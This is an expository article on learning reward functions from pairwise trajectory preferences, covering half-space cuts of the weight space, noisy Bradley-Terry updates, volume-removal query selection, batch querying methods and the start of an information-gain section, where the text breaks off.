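# Inferring Rewards from Trajectory Preferences by Cutting the Set of Consistent Parameters

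## How a preference between two trajectories rules out reward parameters

Preference-based reward learning methods work out what a person wants a robot or other agent to do by having them compare behaviours. The person watches two short behaviours at a time and picks the better one. From these choices, an algorithm infers a reward function, which gives every behaviour a numerical score, with the picked behaviours scoring higher than the rejected ones. A planner or learning algorithm can then search for behaviour that scores well.

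Comparisons appeal to roboticists because people find it hard to rate or demonstrate a robot's behavior. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) points out that people cannot reliably put a number on a robot's action, and that even experts struggle to operate a robot with more than a few degrees of freedom. A competent demonstration can also mislead. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. But a comparison yields only a yes or a no, so a method's success depends on how much information it extracts from each answer.

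A reward function has adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Each time a person says which of two trajectories they prefer, their answer rules out every parameter setting that would have ranked the two the other way. The settings that remain after all the answers describe what the person might want.

### Trajectories, features and the linear reward

Bıyık defines a trajectory as a finite sequence of states and actions. The state describes everything about the world that affects what happens next, and the action is what the agent does at that step. A few seconds of simulated driving, for example, is one trajectory.

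Raw trajectories are long, so most methods first boil each one down to a short list of measurements, its features, written φ. For a car trip, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest the duration in seconds, the cost in dollars and the peak acceleration. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(trajectory) = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

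The weights w are the reward parameters, and learning the reward means learning them.

The reward has to be linear only in the weights, so it can be nonlinear in quantities such as an object's position. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They gave each object three features: its two coordinates relative to the plate, and minus the squared distance from the plate. They included the squared distance because a reward linear in position could only favour pushing the object as far as possible in some direction. When the third feature has a positive weight, the reward peaks at a single spot determined by the weights. However, somebody has to choose the features in advance, and if the person teaching the robot cares about something that no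 feature measures, no number of comparisons will recover it.

### From an answer to a half-space

Suppose the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and suppose the answer is correct. Then A has at least as much reward as B:

w·φ(A) ≥ w·φ(B), which is the same as w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0

The vector in brackets is the feature difference, ψ. The answer "A" means w·ψ ≥ 0, and the answer "B" means w·ψ ≤ 0. For a linear reward, the comparison depends only on ψ. If the feature differences of two pairs of trajectories point in the same direction, the same answer rules out the same values of w for both pairs, even if the trajectories look nothing alike.

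For example, a person might choose between two routes to work, where the features are minutes saved and dollars saved. Route A is 10 minutes faster than route B but costs 4 dollars more, so ψ = (10, −4). If she picks A, then 10 times her weight on minutes is at least 4 times her weight on dollars. If she puts positive weight on money, a minute is therefore worth at least 40 cents to her. Each answer sets a similar bound on how the person trades one feature against another.

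The weights that satisfy w·ψ ≥ 0 form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more than three. It is perpendicular to ψ, and it passes through the origin because w = 0 gives w·ψ = 0 for any ψ. Removing everything on the wrong side of the boundary is called a cut. The parameters considered possible before any answer make up the hypothesis space, and those that survive every cut so far make up the feasible set, also called the version space in machine learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) builds the feasible set by intersecting one half-space per choice, and notes that the result is always convex, meaning that if two weight vectors are feasible, so is every point on the line segment between them.

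Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops also reduce to half-space constraints when the person makes no mistakes. A demonstration imposes many constraints at once, since the demonstrated trajectory must beat every alternative from the same starting point, whereas a comparison imposes one. In a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set when feedback was limited to five pieces. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, because a comparison can involve any two trajectories, including pairs that start in different places.

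### Why the scale of the weights stays unknown

Multiplying w by any positive constant c multiplies every reward by c and changes no ranking, so correct answers can reveal the direction of w but not its length. In the commuting example, the person's answers reveal the price they put on a minute, which is the same whether the two weights are 0.4 and 1 or 40 and 100. A constant added to every reward is also undetectable, because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

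The feasible set is therefore a cone, meaning that if it contains a point, it contains the whole ray from the origin through that point. A cone has infinite volume, which makes it hard to measure progress by the volume that remains. The usual fix is to restrict the length of w. Shi and Knox put w on the unit sphere, where n weights have only n − 1 degrees of freedom. Bıyık and Sadigh, like Larian and colleagues, allow any w in the unit ball, so its length is at most 1. The feasible set is then the part of the cone on the sphere or inside the ball, which in two dimensions is an arc or a wedge.

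### An example on the unit circle

With two features, each weight vector on the unit circle corresponds to an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, and the whole process can be worked through by hand. Suppose the person's true w is at 50 degrees, or about (0.64, 0.77). She answers five questions, all correctly, and prefers A each time because w·ψ is positive.

| Feature difference ψ | w·ψ at the true w | Angles the answer allows | Surviving arc | Width |
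|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.64 | −90° to 90° | −90° to 90° | 180° |
| (0, 1) | 0.77 | 0° to 180° | 0° to 90° | 90° |
| (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 45° to 225° | 45° to 90° | 45° |
| (2.414, −1) | 0.79 | −112.5° to 67.5° | 45° to 67.5° | 22.5° |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | −45° to 135° | 45° to 67.5° | 22.5° |

The first two answers show only that both features are desirable. Shi and Knox don't need these answers because they start from positive weights, which assumes that someone has already oriented each feature so that more is better. The third answer shows that the second feature matters at least as much as the first, and the fourth shows that it matters at most 2.414 times as much. Mirenzi and Admoni measure this progress in bits. A cut that halves the feasible set gives one bit, a cut that leaves a quarter gives two, and the bits from successive cuts add up. Four halvings therefore give four bits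 and reduce the feasible set from 360 degrees to 360/2⁴ = 22.5 degrees.

The fifth question is redundant because its answer was certain in advance and so rules out no parameters. Every w between 45 and 67.5 degrees has two positive weights, so it assigns a higher reward to the trajectory with more of both features. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) screens out such pairs before anyone sees them. It requires the feasible set to contain at least one set of parameters that ranks A first and at least one that ranks B first, so that either answer rules out some parameters.

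Most queries become redundant if nobody screens them. Suppose the direction of ψ were random, spread evenly around the circle. A wrong w at an angle of α degrees from the true one would disagree with it on only a fraction α/180 of comparisons, so values of w close to the true one are very hard to eliminate. On average, k random comparisons leave 1/(k + 1) of the circle. Four of them leave 72 degrees, while the four in the table left 22.5. Getting below one degree takes nine comparisons if each halves the remaining set, but about 360 if they are random.

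*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that randomly sampled half-spaces shrink the ambiguity exponentially. That result differs from this arithmetic because the proof assumes finitely many hypotheses and half-spaces, which gives every wrong hypothesis some positive minimum chance of being ruled out by the next random pair. On a continuous circle there is no such minimum, because wrong weights can be arbitrarily close to the true ones.

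Real tasks can be worse than the even circle, because the environment determines which feature differences are possible. One of Larian and colleagues' test worlds is a grid where stepping on lava has a weight of −8 and no other feature has a weight below −2. Randomly sampled pairs of trajectories there rarely differ in lava contact, so random comparisons often give no information about the most important weight. Larian and colleagues also prove that if one environment's trajectories can't produce feature differences in a direction that another's can, some wrong weights remain consistent with every comparison possible in the first environment, no matter how many questions are asked there.

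### What changes with more features

The method looks more effective on a circle than it does in higher dimensions, because a single angle describes the whole feasible set and halving the set halves the uncertainty. Let d be the number of free dimensions, so that d = 1 for the circle and d = 10 for a sphere of eleven weights. For a region of roughly fixed shape, volume grows as the d-th power of width, so halving the volume multiplies the width by 2 to the power −1/d on average over the directions. With d = 10 that factor is 0.933, so a perfect halving reduces the width by less than 7 percent. Making the region half as wide takes ten halvings, which leave about a thousandth of the volume. A single cut may halve the width in one direction, but then it leaves the other nine unchanged.

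By the same arithmetic, narrowing the region a hundredfold takes about 7 halvings on the circle and about 66 with d = 10. In general, the number of halvings is d times the base-2 logarithm of the narrowing factor. Shi and Knox's guarantee has this form, with on the order of n log κ comparisons for n weights, where κ is n times the ratio of the initial radius to the permitted error. The result is theoretical, with no experiments, and it assumes that a pair of trajectories can be constructed for any ψ.

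Mirenzi and Admoni ran simulations with between 10 and 30 features. They score a learner by its alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights it has not ruled out. When the learner picked questions that split its remaining candidates evenly, reaching an alignment of 0.8 took about 1.6 comparisons per feature, so about 16 questions with 10 features and 48 with 30. Their lower bound also grows linearly with the number of features, because the share of the sphere within a fixed angle of the true w shrinks exponentially as features are added. The bound is very loose, at about 7 bits for 30 features and an alignment of 0.8, and they use it only to establish the linear growth. Real tasks probably need more than 1.6 comparisons per feature, because the simulation allowed questions in every direction.

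### The soft version

A hard cut assumes that the person never errs, and [one wrong answer can delete the true reward for good](#).

 Most methods therefore replace the certain answer with a probable one. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A a logistic function of the reward difference:

P(A preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ))

When the two trajectories have equal reward, the chance that the person prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward advantage grows. β measures how consistently the person answers. At β = 0 she chooses either trajectory with equal probability, and as β approaches infinity the formula becomes the hard cut.

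In place of a feasible set, the learner now keeps a belief, a probability distribution p(w) over the parameters, and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

new p(w) ∝ P(answer | w) × old p(w)

Each answer scales the probability of every w in proportion to how likely that answer was under w. If the belief starts uniform around the circle and the answer to the first question from the table, ψ = (1, 0), is "A", the half of the circle that a hard cut would have deleted still holds about 35 percent of the probability when β = 1, and less than 5 percent when β = 10. The probability of a w never reaches zero, so later answers can raise it again.

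The soft update changes which questions are worth asking. Repeating a question is pointless under a hard cut, but under the Bradley-Terry model a second identical answer shifts the belief further. The length of ψ, which made no difference to the hard cut, now matters too, because a larger difference in reward makes the answer more reliable. With β = 1, the person in the example prefers A with a probability of only 0.53 on the third question, which split the arc from 45 to 90 degrees. She is surest on the fifth question, where the probability is 0.80, even though that question was redundant under the hard cut.

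In the formula, β and the length of w appear only as a product, so a w of length 2 with β = 1 predicts the same answers as a w of length 1 with β = 2. Noisy answers therefore give information about the product, but not about β and the length of w separately. Bıyık and Sadigh leave β out and let w range over the unit ball, so the length of w, which is at most 1, takes the place of β.

### When the reward is not linear

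Nothing in the logic of a cut requires a linear reward. Write R_θ for a reward function with parameters θ, which might be the weights of a neural network. If the person prefers A to B, the surviving parameters are those with

R_θ(A) − R_θ(B) ≥ 0

Xie and colleagues use this general form. They intersect the current feasible set with such a region after each answer, so each new set is contained in the previous one. If the true parameters were in the initial hypothesis space and every answer is correct, they remain in every later set.

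When the reward is not linear in its parameters, the feasible set may no longer be convex. A very small network shows this: R = θ₁θ₂x₁ − x₂, where x₁ passes through two weights in a row and x₂ is subtracted at a fixed rate. If A exceeds B by one unit in both features, the answer "A" means θ₁θ₂ ≥ 1. The boundary is a hyperbola, and the feasible set has two separate pieces, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The points (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are both feasible and define the same reward function, but their average, (0, 0), is not feasible. Averaging the surviving parameters, which is always safe for a linear reward, can therefore produce a reward that the answers have already ruled out. The volume of the feasible set also becomes a doubtful measure of the remaining uncertainty, since many parameter settings define the same reward.

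Outside a linear setting, the feasible set remains well defined and loses only its convexity. Shi and Knox therefore go too far when they write that half-spaces and feasible regions are "only sensible in a linear setting", though they are right about half-spaces and about the convex optimisation their own method relies on. Losing convexity is still a serious problem, because convexity makes a high-dimensional set practical to store and sample.

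### From version spaces to rewards

Learning by elimination is much older than its use for rewards. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a program that kept track of all the rules consistent with its training data and removed those that conflicted with each new instance. It was applied in Meta-DENDRAL, a system that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The method was brittle because a version space can easily collapse to the empty set, according to artint.info's *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, had each piece of information define its own set of acceptable hypotheses and learned by intersecting the sets, which also gave him a way to handle ambiguous and inconsistent data. The construction in this section does the same with half-spaces of weights in place of his sets of classifiers.

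Xie and colleagues date the early work on learning rewards from preferences to between 2010 and 2014, and most of that work used weights on linear features. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) puts a probability distribution over a continuous space of possible weights. Its algorithm, demonstrated in a driving simulator, synthesises each new pair of trajectories so that a person's preference between them would remove as much of that space as possible.

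## Volume removal: choosing the query that cuts most

For Sadigh and colleagues, a query is a pair of short simulated drives. Both drives have the same starting state and the same actions by another vehicle, and they differ only in the actions of the car under test. The starting state and the actions are all continuous, so there are infinitely many queries to choose from. Volume removal means choosing the query that removes the most belief under whichever answer removes less.

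### Scoring a query by its worse answer

Suppose 1,000 samples of w represent the current belief, and each sample gives a higher reward to one of two trajectories, A or B. If 500 samples rank A first and 500 rank B first, either answer removes 500 samples. If the split is 900 to 100, the answer "B" would remove 900 samples, but the more likely answer, "A", would remove only 100. The first query therefore scores 500 and the second 100.

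Averaging over the two answers would rank these queries the same way, because the uneven one removes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900 = 180 samples on average. But the average depends on how likely each answer is under the belief, which may be badly wrong early on, whereas a query removes at least the minimum whichever answer the person gives.

When answers are noisy, a sample loses some of its weight instead of disappearing, and the score becomes

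score = min { E[1 − p(A | w)], E[1 − p(B | w)] }

p(A | w) is the likelihood of the answer "A" if w is the true parameter vector, so 1 − p(A | w) is the share of w's weight removed when the person picks A. E is the average over the current belief. "Volume" means the total weight before Bayes' rule rescales it to 1. With hard cuts and a uniform starting belief, the weight removed is literally the volume of the region that the answer deletes.

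### A likelihood that keeps the belief in one piece

In place of the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, the method uses a simpler one:

p(I | w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ))

where I is +1 if the person picks A and −1 if she picks B. Any w that agrees with the answer keeps all its weight. A w that disagrees loses more the further it is on the wrong side of the boundary. It keeps 90 percent of its weight if it is wrong by 0.1, 37 percent if it is wrong by 1, and 5 percent if it is wrong by 3. The values for the two answers add up to more than 1, so they aren't true probabilities, but they never exceed the logistic ones by more than a factor of two.

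In Sadigh and colleagues' method, the belief is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Such a distribution has a single peak region, so a random walk can't get stuck around one peak while most of the probability lies around another. The starting belief, uniform over the unit ball, is log-concave because the ball is convex. The logarithm of the likelihood above is min(0, I w·ψ), which is concave because it is the minimum of two linear functions of w. Each answer multiplies the belief by a likelihood, which adds their logarithms, and a sum of concave functions is concave. The belief therefore stays log-concave after any number of answers, even if some contradict each other.

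The logistic curve is also log-concave, so the simpler formula isn't needed for this purpose. The reason Bıyık and Sadigh give for it is that it speeds up sampling. The argument does require a linear reward, however. With the reward θ₁θ₂x₁ − x₂ from the previous section, the exponent is not linear in the parameters, and the belief can have two separate peaks.

The simpler formula also favours pairs of trajectories that differ clearly. Suppose 500 samples have w·ψ = 0.1 and the other 500 have w·ψ = −0.1. Either answer removes only 500 × (1 − e^−0.1), or about 48 samples' worth of weight. If the values are 3 and −3, either answer removes about 475. A lopsided split can even score higher than an even one. With 700 samples at 2 and 300 at −2, the score is about 259, compared with about 197 for an even split at 0.5 and −0.5. With the logistic curve in the score, all of these even splits would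 get 500, and so would two identical trajectories, which is why the objective can then favour near-identical pairs.

### One round of questioning

Bıyık and Sadigh restate the 2017 method in enough detail to follow it through one round.

1. The program draws samples of w from the current belief with the adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the unit ball. At each step it proposes a random move and compares the belief's weight at the new point with its weight at the old one. If the new weight is higher, the walk moves there. If it is lower, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two weights. In the long run the walk visits each region in proportion to its weight. "Adaptive" means that the program adjusts the size and direction of its proposals to the spread of the points it has already visited.

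2. The program scores a candidate query. It runs the simulator forward from the starting state under each of the two action sequences, measures the features of the two resulting trajectories, and subtracts them to get ψ. It then averages the two removals over the samples and takes the smaller average.

3. A quasi-Newton method improves the candidate. This is a hill-climbing procedure that estimates the curvature of the score as well as its slope. It adjusts the starting state, the other vehicle's actions and the car's two action sequences until no small change raises the score.

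4. The person watches both trajectories and picks one.

5. The program updates the belief by Bayes' rule and returns to the first step.

The samples make the third step possible. The shape of the belief has no simple formula, so the program can't differentiate the expected removal directly. Replacing the belief with a fixed list of samples makes the score an ordinary average, and the program can then compute how a small change in steering would affect it. The simulator produces every trajectory, so the queries obey the car's dynamics. A method that searched over feature differences alone might choose a ψ that no pair of drives could produce.

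The score depends only on the current belief, so it can also take into account information from other sources. Bıyık applies volume removal to other kinds of comparative feedback and combines it with demonstrations, but he requires the demonstrations to be added to the belief before any active comparison. If the comparisons came first, the program would use some of them on regions that a demonstration would have ruled out.

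### What the guarantee promises

Volume removal is a greedy rule that picks the query with the largest guaranteed immediate cut, regardless of how that query might set up the next. Planning the best whole sequence of queries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. But Sadigh and colleagues show that the greedy rule can't fall too far behind the best plan. Their proof relies on adaptive submodularity, a formal version of diminishing returns for decisions that depend on earlier answers. It requires that a query never removes more volume after extra answers than it would have before them.

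Volume removal has this property because weight can only go down. The answer "A" removes a fixed fraction of the weight at each w, 1 − p(A | w). If earlier answers have reduced the weight there, the same fraction removes less. This holds at every w, so it also holds for the total weight removed.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the best adaptive strategy can remove a volume V with k queries, whatever the answers, and the greedy rule has so far removed less than V. If the program now followed the best strategy from its first query, those k queries would make up the shortfall. By diminishing returns, at least one of them would make up at least 1/k of it if asked immediately. The greedy rule picks a query at least as good, so each greedy query multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − 1/k. After k ln(1/ε) greedy queries, the shortfall is at most εV.

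With ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy, the greedy rule removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For ε = 0.05, the factor is ln 20, or about 3, so if the best strategy uses 10 queries, 30 greedy queries remove at least 95 percent as much. With an equal number of queries, the greedy rule removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as much.

The proof assumes that the program finds the query with the highest score. In practice, the program estimates the score from a finite number of samples, and its non-convex search may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. The theorem doesn't account for either source of error. The search is more worrying because nothing limits how bad a local maximum can be.

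The theorem also gives no absolute number of queries. Sadigh and colleagues mention in their abstract a bound on the number of iterations required to converge, but this bound is a multiple of what the best strategy needs. If the environment can't produce trajectories that differ in an important feature, even the best strategy needs a very large number of queries, and the bound allows three times as many.

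With ten free dimensions, removing 95 percent of the volume leaves the feasible set about 74 percent as wide as before, so a useful guarantee needs a much smaller ε. Suppose the best strategy halves the feasible set 10 times, leaving about a thousandth of it. Guaranteeing that the greedy rule leaves at most about twice that requires an ε of about 0.001, which means 69 queries. With 20 halvings, it takes 277 queries, because the number of queries grows with the square of the number of halvings. The greedy rule should do much better than this wherever even splits are available, since it would choose them and halve the set with each query. The theorem is most useful when no available query splits the belief evenly, because it shows that greedy choices are still reasonable.

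### Measuring whether the learned weights are right

In a simulation, the experimenter picks the true weights, has a program answer queries according to them, and compares the learned weights with the truth. Sadigh and colleagues introduced the measure that Bıyık and Sadigh also use:

m = (w_true · ŵ) / (|w_true| |ŵ|)

where ŵ is the mean of the belief. This is the cosine of the angle between the true and the estimated weights, so it ignores their lengths. It equals 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. An m of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and an m of 0.99 to 8 degrees.

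Because m depends only on the mean, it can be high while the learner is still very uncertain. For example, if the belief is spread evenly over a 90-degree arc centred on the true w, m is exactly 1. Mirenzi and Admoni's alignment score, which averages the cosine over all remaining candidates, is 0.90 for the same arc.

The value of m also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the estimate is (1, 0.5), which gives m = 0.95. Recording the second feature in units a tenth as large shrinks its true and estimated weights tenfold and raises m to 0.999. The estimate still undervalues that feature by half and ranks every pair of trajectories as before. Values of m are therefore hard to compare across tasks.

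In the driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method converged to the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose queries actively and methods that didn't synthesise them. They then tested it with real people, whose true weights are unknown, so m can't be computed. When discussing their own study, Bıyık and Sadigh mention that the driving weights learned for different people in this earlier study were very close to each other. They attribute this to the task, since most people want a car to drive in much the same way. The agreement is reassuring, but it is a weak test of whether a method can pick up individual tastes.

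When Bıyık and Sadigh later ran the 2017 method on four more simulated robot tasks, it did poorly on two of them, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball into a basket. They suspect that the search for the best query got stuck at local maxima. If so, the error that the theorem does not account for is large enough to matter in practice.

### Asking ten questions at a time

The 2017 method is also slow, because the program must rerun the random walk and the search over trajectories before each new question while the person waits. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per query on the driving task. They instead choose a batch of b queries at once, with b = 10 in most of their experiments, and update the belief only after the person has answered all of them. If the goal is to learn a group's shared preferences, several people can also answer different questions from a batch at the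 same time.

A batch can yield less information than the same number of questions asked one at a time, because its later questions can't depend on earlier answers. On the circle from the previous section, ten questions asked one at a time can halve the feasible set ten times, which leaves an arc of about a third of a degree. Ten questions fixed in advance correspond to ten lines through the centre, which divide the circle into at most 20 arcs with an average width of 18 degrees. The loss is smaller when there are more features. With four features, as in the driving task, ten cuts divide the space of weights into at most 260 pieces, so the batch yields at most about 8 bits instead of 10.

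The queries in a batch can also duplicate each other. An ideal batch would maximise the joint entropy of the answers, which is the learner's total uncertainty about them in bits. Two copies of an evenly split query have a joint entropy of 1 bit, while two unrelated, evenly split queries have 2 bits. Finding this batch would take an exhaustive search over combinations of queries, so Bıyık and Sadigh approximate it.

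The program samples 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and computes ψ for each only once, at the start. For every batch, it scores each pair by the entropy of its answer, keeps the 200 best, and picks ten of them by one of four methods.

Greedy selection, the simplest method, takes the ten queries with the highest scores. High-scoring queries tend to be similar, so the batch often contains near-duplicates. In Bıyık and Sadigh's illustration, the greedy picks all cluster near the centre of the space of feature differences.

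Medoid selection groups the 200 feature differences into ten clusters and takes the medoid of each, the member with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. K-means would instead return the average of each cluster, which may not be the ψ of any pair of trajectories or may have a low score.

Boundary medoid selection discards every feature difference inside the convex hull of the 200, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. It then clusters those left on the boundary. These lie further apart on average, so the batch is more varied.

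Successive elimination finds the two feature differences that are closest together, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left. Suppose we need to choose a batch of two from four candidates with ψ = (1, 0), (1, 0.1), (0, 1) and (0.2, 1.1), in descending order of score. Greedy selection takes the first two, which are nearly the same question. Successive elimination drops (1, 0.1) for being close to (1, 0), then (0.2, 1.1) for being close to (0, 1), which leaves two questions about different features.

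All of these methods except greedy selection measure similarity by the ordinary distance between feature differences. This distance is an imperfect guide to redundancy because swapping the two trajectories in a query turns ψ into −ψ, which may be far from ψ even though the query is the same.

### The factor b in the guarantee

Bıyık and Sadigh extend the 2017 guarantee to greedy selection and successive elimination. Both methods always keep the highest-scoring query, because successive elimination deletes a query only in favour of a higher-scoring one. Each batch therefore contains the query that the one-at-a-time method would have asked. The proof pessimistically assumes that the other b − 1 queries remove nothing, so the bound on the number of queries grows by a factor of b, to b ln(1/ε) times what the best adaptive strategy needs. For batches of ten and ε = 0.05, that is about 30 times.

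The bound on the number of batches is still only about 3 times the number of queries the best strategy needs, so the theorem does limit how often the program has to stop and compute. But it gives no reason to prefer one batch method to another. Greedy selection and successive elimination have the same guarantee but perform very differently, and the two medoid methods beat greedy selection without a guarantee. Like the original theorem, this one ignores the errors from sampling w and from non-convex optimisation. It also ignores the error from using a finite pool of trajectory pairs.

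### How the batch methods performed

Bıyık and Sadigh compared the methods on an artificial system whose features equal its control inputs, so that random inputs cover the feature space evenly. They simulated a person who answered with logistic noise, and averaged the results over ten runs. The one-at-a-time method needed the fewest queries to reach a given m, followed by successive elimination, boundary medoids, medoids, greedy selection and random queries. The three methods that spread out the batch were all significantly better than greedy selection, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoids. The evidence for the rest of the order is weaker, with p-values of up to 0.13.

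The ranking was less clear on the five robot tasks, where the simulated person never made a mistake. Successive elimination was best on two tasks, driving a car up a mountain and tossing a ball, but the batch methods were hard to tell apart on the other three. The batch methods also avoided the one-at-a-time method's problems with the lander and the tosser, because they choose queries from a fixed pool instead of finding them by hill climbing.

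The largest difference was in how long the program took to produce a query. The 2018 figures below are averages in seconds, and the last column gives the range over the four batch methods.

| Task | Features | One at a time | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 96.4 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Swimmer | 3 | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 |
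| Tosser | 4 | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 |

In a blog post about the work, Bıyık and Sadigh put the speed-up at 15 to 50 times. For a session of 150 driving queries, it would cut the computing time from more than three hours to about 14 minutes.

Only part of this speed-up comes from batching. The batch methods used pre-sampled trajectory pairs, while the one-at-a-time method searched the continuous space afresh for each query. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this difference could bias the comparison, but reply that the sampling is easy to run in parallel and that a one-at-a-time method with the same pool would still need a new random walk and a new search of the pool for every query.

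The table allows a rough estimate of how much batching and the pool each contributed. If the averages come from dividing the time for a batch by ten, a whole batch took about 55 seconds on the driving task and about 40 on the others. Choosing one query from the same pool can't take longer than choosing ten, so the pool alone would have cut the time per query from 79 seconds to at most about 55 on the driving task, and from 189 to at most about 40 on the Swimmer task. Batching accounts for at most a factor of ten, and the pool accounts for the rest. The results still support the conclusion that batches save a lot of time, but a figure of 50 overstates the effect of batching alone.

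A larger batch saves more computing time but makes each query less informative. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because the earliest queries are the most informative. With a fixed batch size of ten, the program has to choose the first ten queries at random.

### Ten people and 150 questions

Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 queries, chosen by successive elimination, for the driving and ball-tossing tasks. In the driving task, the four features measured the car's speed, how well it kept to its lane, how straight it was heading and how well it avoided other vehicles. Eight of the ten people had similar weights that matched ordinary driving. Of the remaining two, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to go faster. The belief about these two people's weights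 was also less certain than the belief about the others'.

People's preferences varied more in the tossing task. The simulated arm could throw a ball towards a green or a red basket, and three people preferred the red one. Among those who preferred the green basket, some still preferred the red one to missing both. Others preferred a long throw to one into the red basket, since a long throw at least counted as an attempt at the green one. Another group had similar preferences to the first, but the learned weights were less certain because these people didn't know how to compare throws that landed between the baskets.

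About 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving in a test where the speed was fixed and the program optimised only the steering. The tossing task took about 100 queries to converge reasonably well. Both tasks have four weights, which leave three free dimensions, so by the arithmetic of the previous section about 20 perfect halvings would narrow the feasible set a hundredfold. People needed several times as many queries to reach a less exact standard. Some of the gap must come from noisy answers and some from batching, but the study can't separate the two because it had no comparison group. The study aimed to show that the method can learn from people at all, and the different tossing preferences are better evidence of that than the driving weights, which were similar for most people.

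### Batches that repel duplicates

The batch methods of 2018 handle quality and variety separately: they first keep the queries with high scores, then choose a varied batch from them. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in a single formula. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets in which similar items rarely occur together. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from the items' scores and similarities. For two queries with scores of 1 and a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s². This is 1 for two unrelated queries and about 0.1 for two with a similarity of 0.95, so the second pair is about a tenth as likely to form a batch.

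The same formula can also reduce duplicates across batches. If the program conditions the distribution on the questions it has already asked, it is less likely to choose new ones that resemble them. One setting controls how strongly the distribution penalizes similarity between questions, and another controls how much weight it gives the scores.

The program can either draw a batch at random from this distribution or look for the most probable one. Finding the most probable batch exactly is NP-hard. Bıyık and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within a factor of eᵏ of the highest probability for a batch of k queries. This is the best possible kind of guarantee, but it is loose, since the factor is about 22,000 for ten queries. A greedy search needs less computation and has an even weaker guarantee, but it still gave competitive results. On four robot tasks, choosing the approximately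 most probable batch significantly outperformed the four 2018 methods in all but one comparison, where the difference wasn't significant.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), the journal version of the batch work, still starts from the trade-off that active querying produces more informative data but takes computing time and makes it harder to collect answers in parallel. By then, researchers had found a more basic problem with the volume-removal score. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for active preference-based learning, cites work that found the optimisation ill-posed and identified cases where it fails. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), choosing queries by information gain required fewer comparisons than volume removal, and participants preferred the resulting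 behaviour.

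## Information gain: when the largest cut is a poor question

Suppose a program is learning how fast a person wants her car to merge into traffic, and its belief is uniform between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To guarantee the largest cut, the program splits that range in half by showing her one merge at 24.9 miles per hour and another at 25.1. She can't see any difference, so her answer is little better than a coin flip. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues first raised this objection in 2019, in *Asking Easy Questions*, and the example comes from the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They argue that a program should choose queries by information gain, which accounts for how reliably a person can answer.

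### Why identical trajectories get the top score

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1 for every w. If a is the average of p(A | w) over the belief, which is the program's predicted chance of hearing "A", the volume-removal score simplifies to

score = min(a, 1 − a)

The score can't exceed one half, and it reaches one half whenever the program predicts both answers with equal probability.

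If the two trajectories are identical, ψ = 0 and p(A | w) = 1 / (1 + e⁰) = 1/2 for every w, so a = 1/2 and the score is at its maximum. But either answer halves the weight at every w, so the belief is unchanged after normalizing. Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that when the person picks the best of K trajectories, K identical ones always reach the maximum score. They conclude that volume removal works in practice because its search for the best query tends to get stuck at a local maximum before it finds this useless query.

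The failure depends on the answer model. Under the 2017 likelihood, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), both answers to a pair of identical trajectories have a likelihood of 1 at every w, so neither answer removes anything and the score is 0, the lowest possible. The objection therefore applies to programs that use the logistic curve in the volume-removal score. Accounts of the original program differ. Bıyık and Sadigh restate the 2017 method with the min(1, exp(I w·ψ)) likelihood, while *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) attributes a logistic likelihood to it.

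### Measuring what an answer can teach

Information gain measures uncertainty by entropy. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

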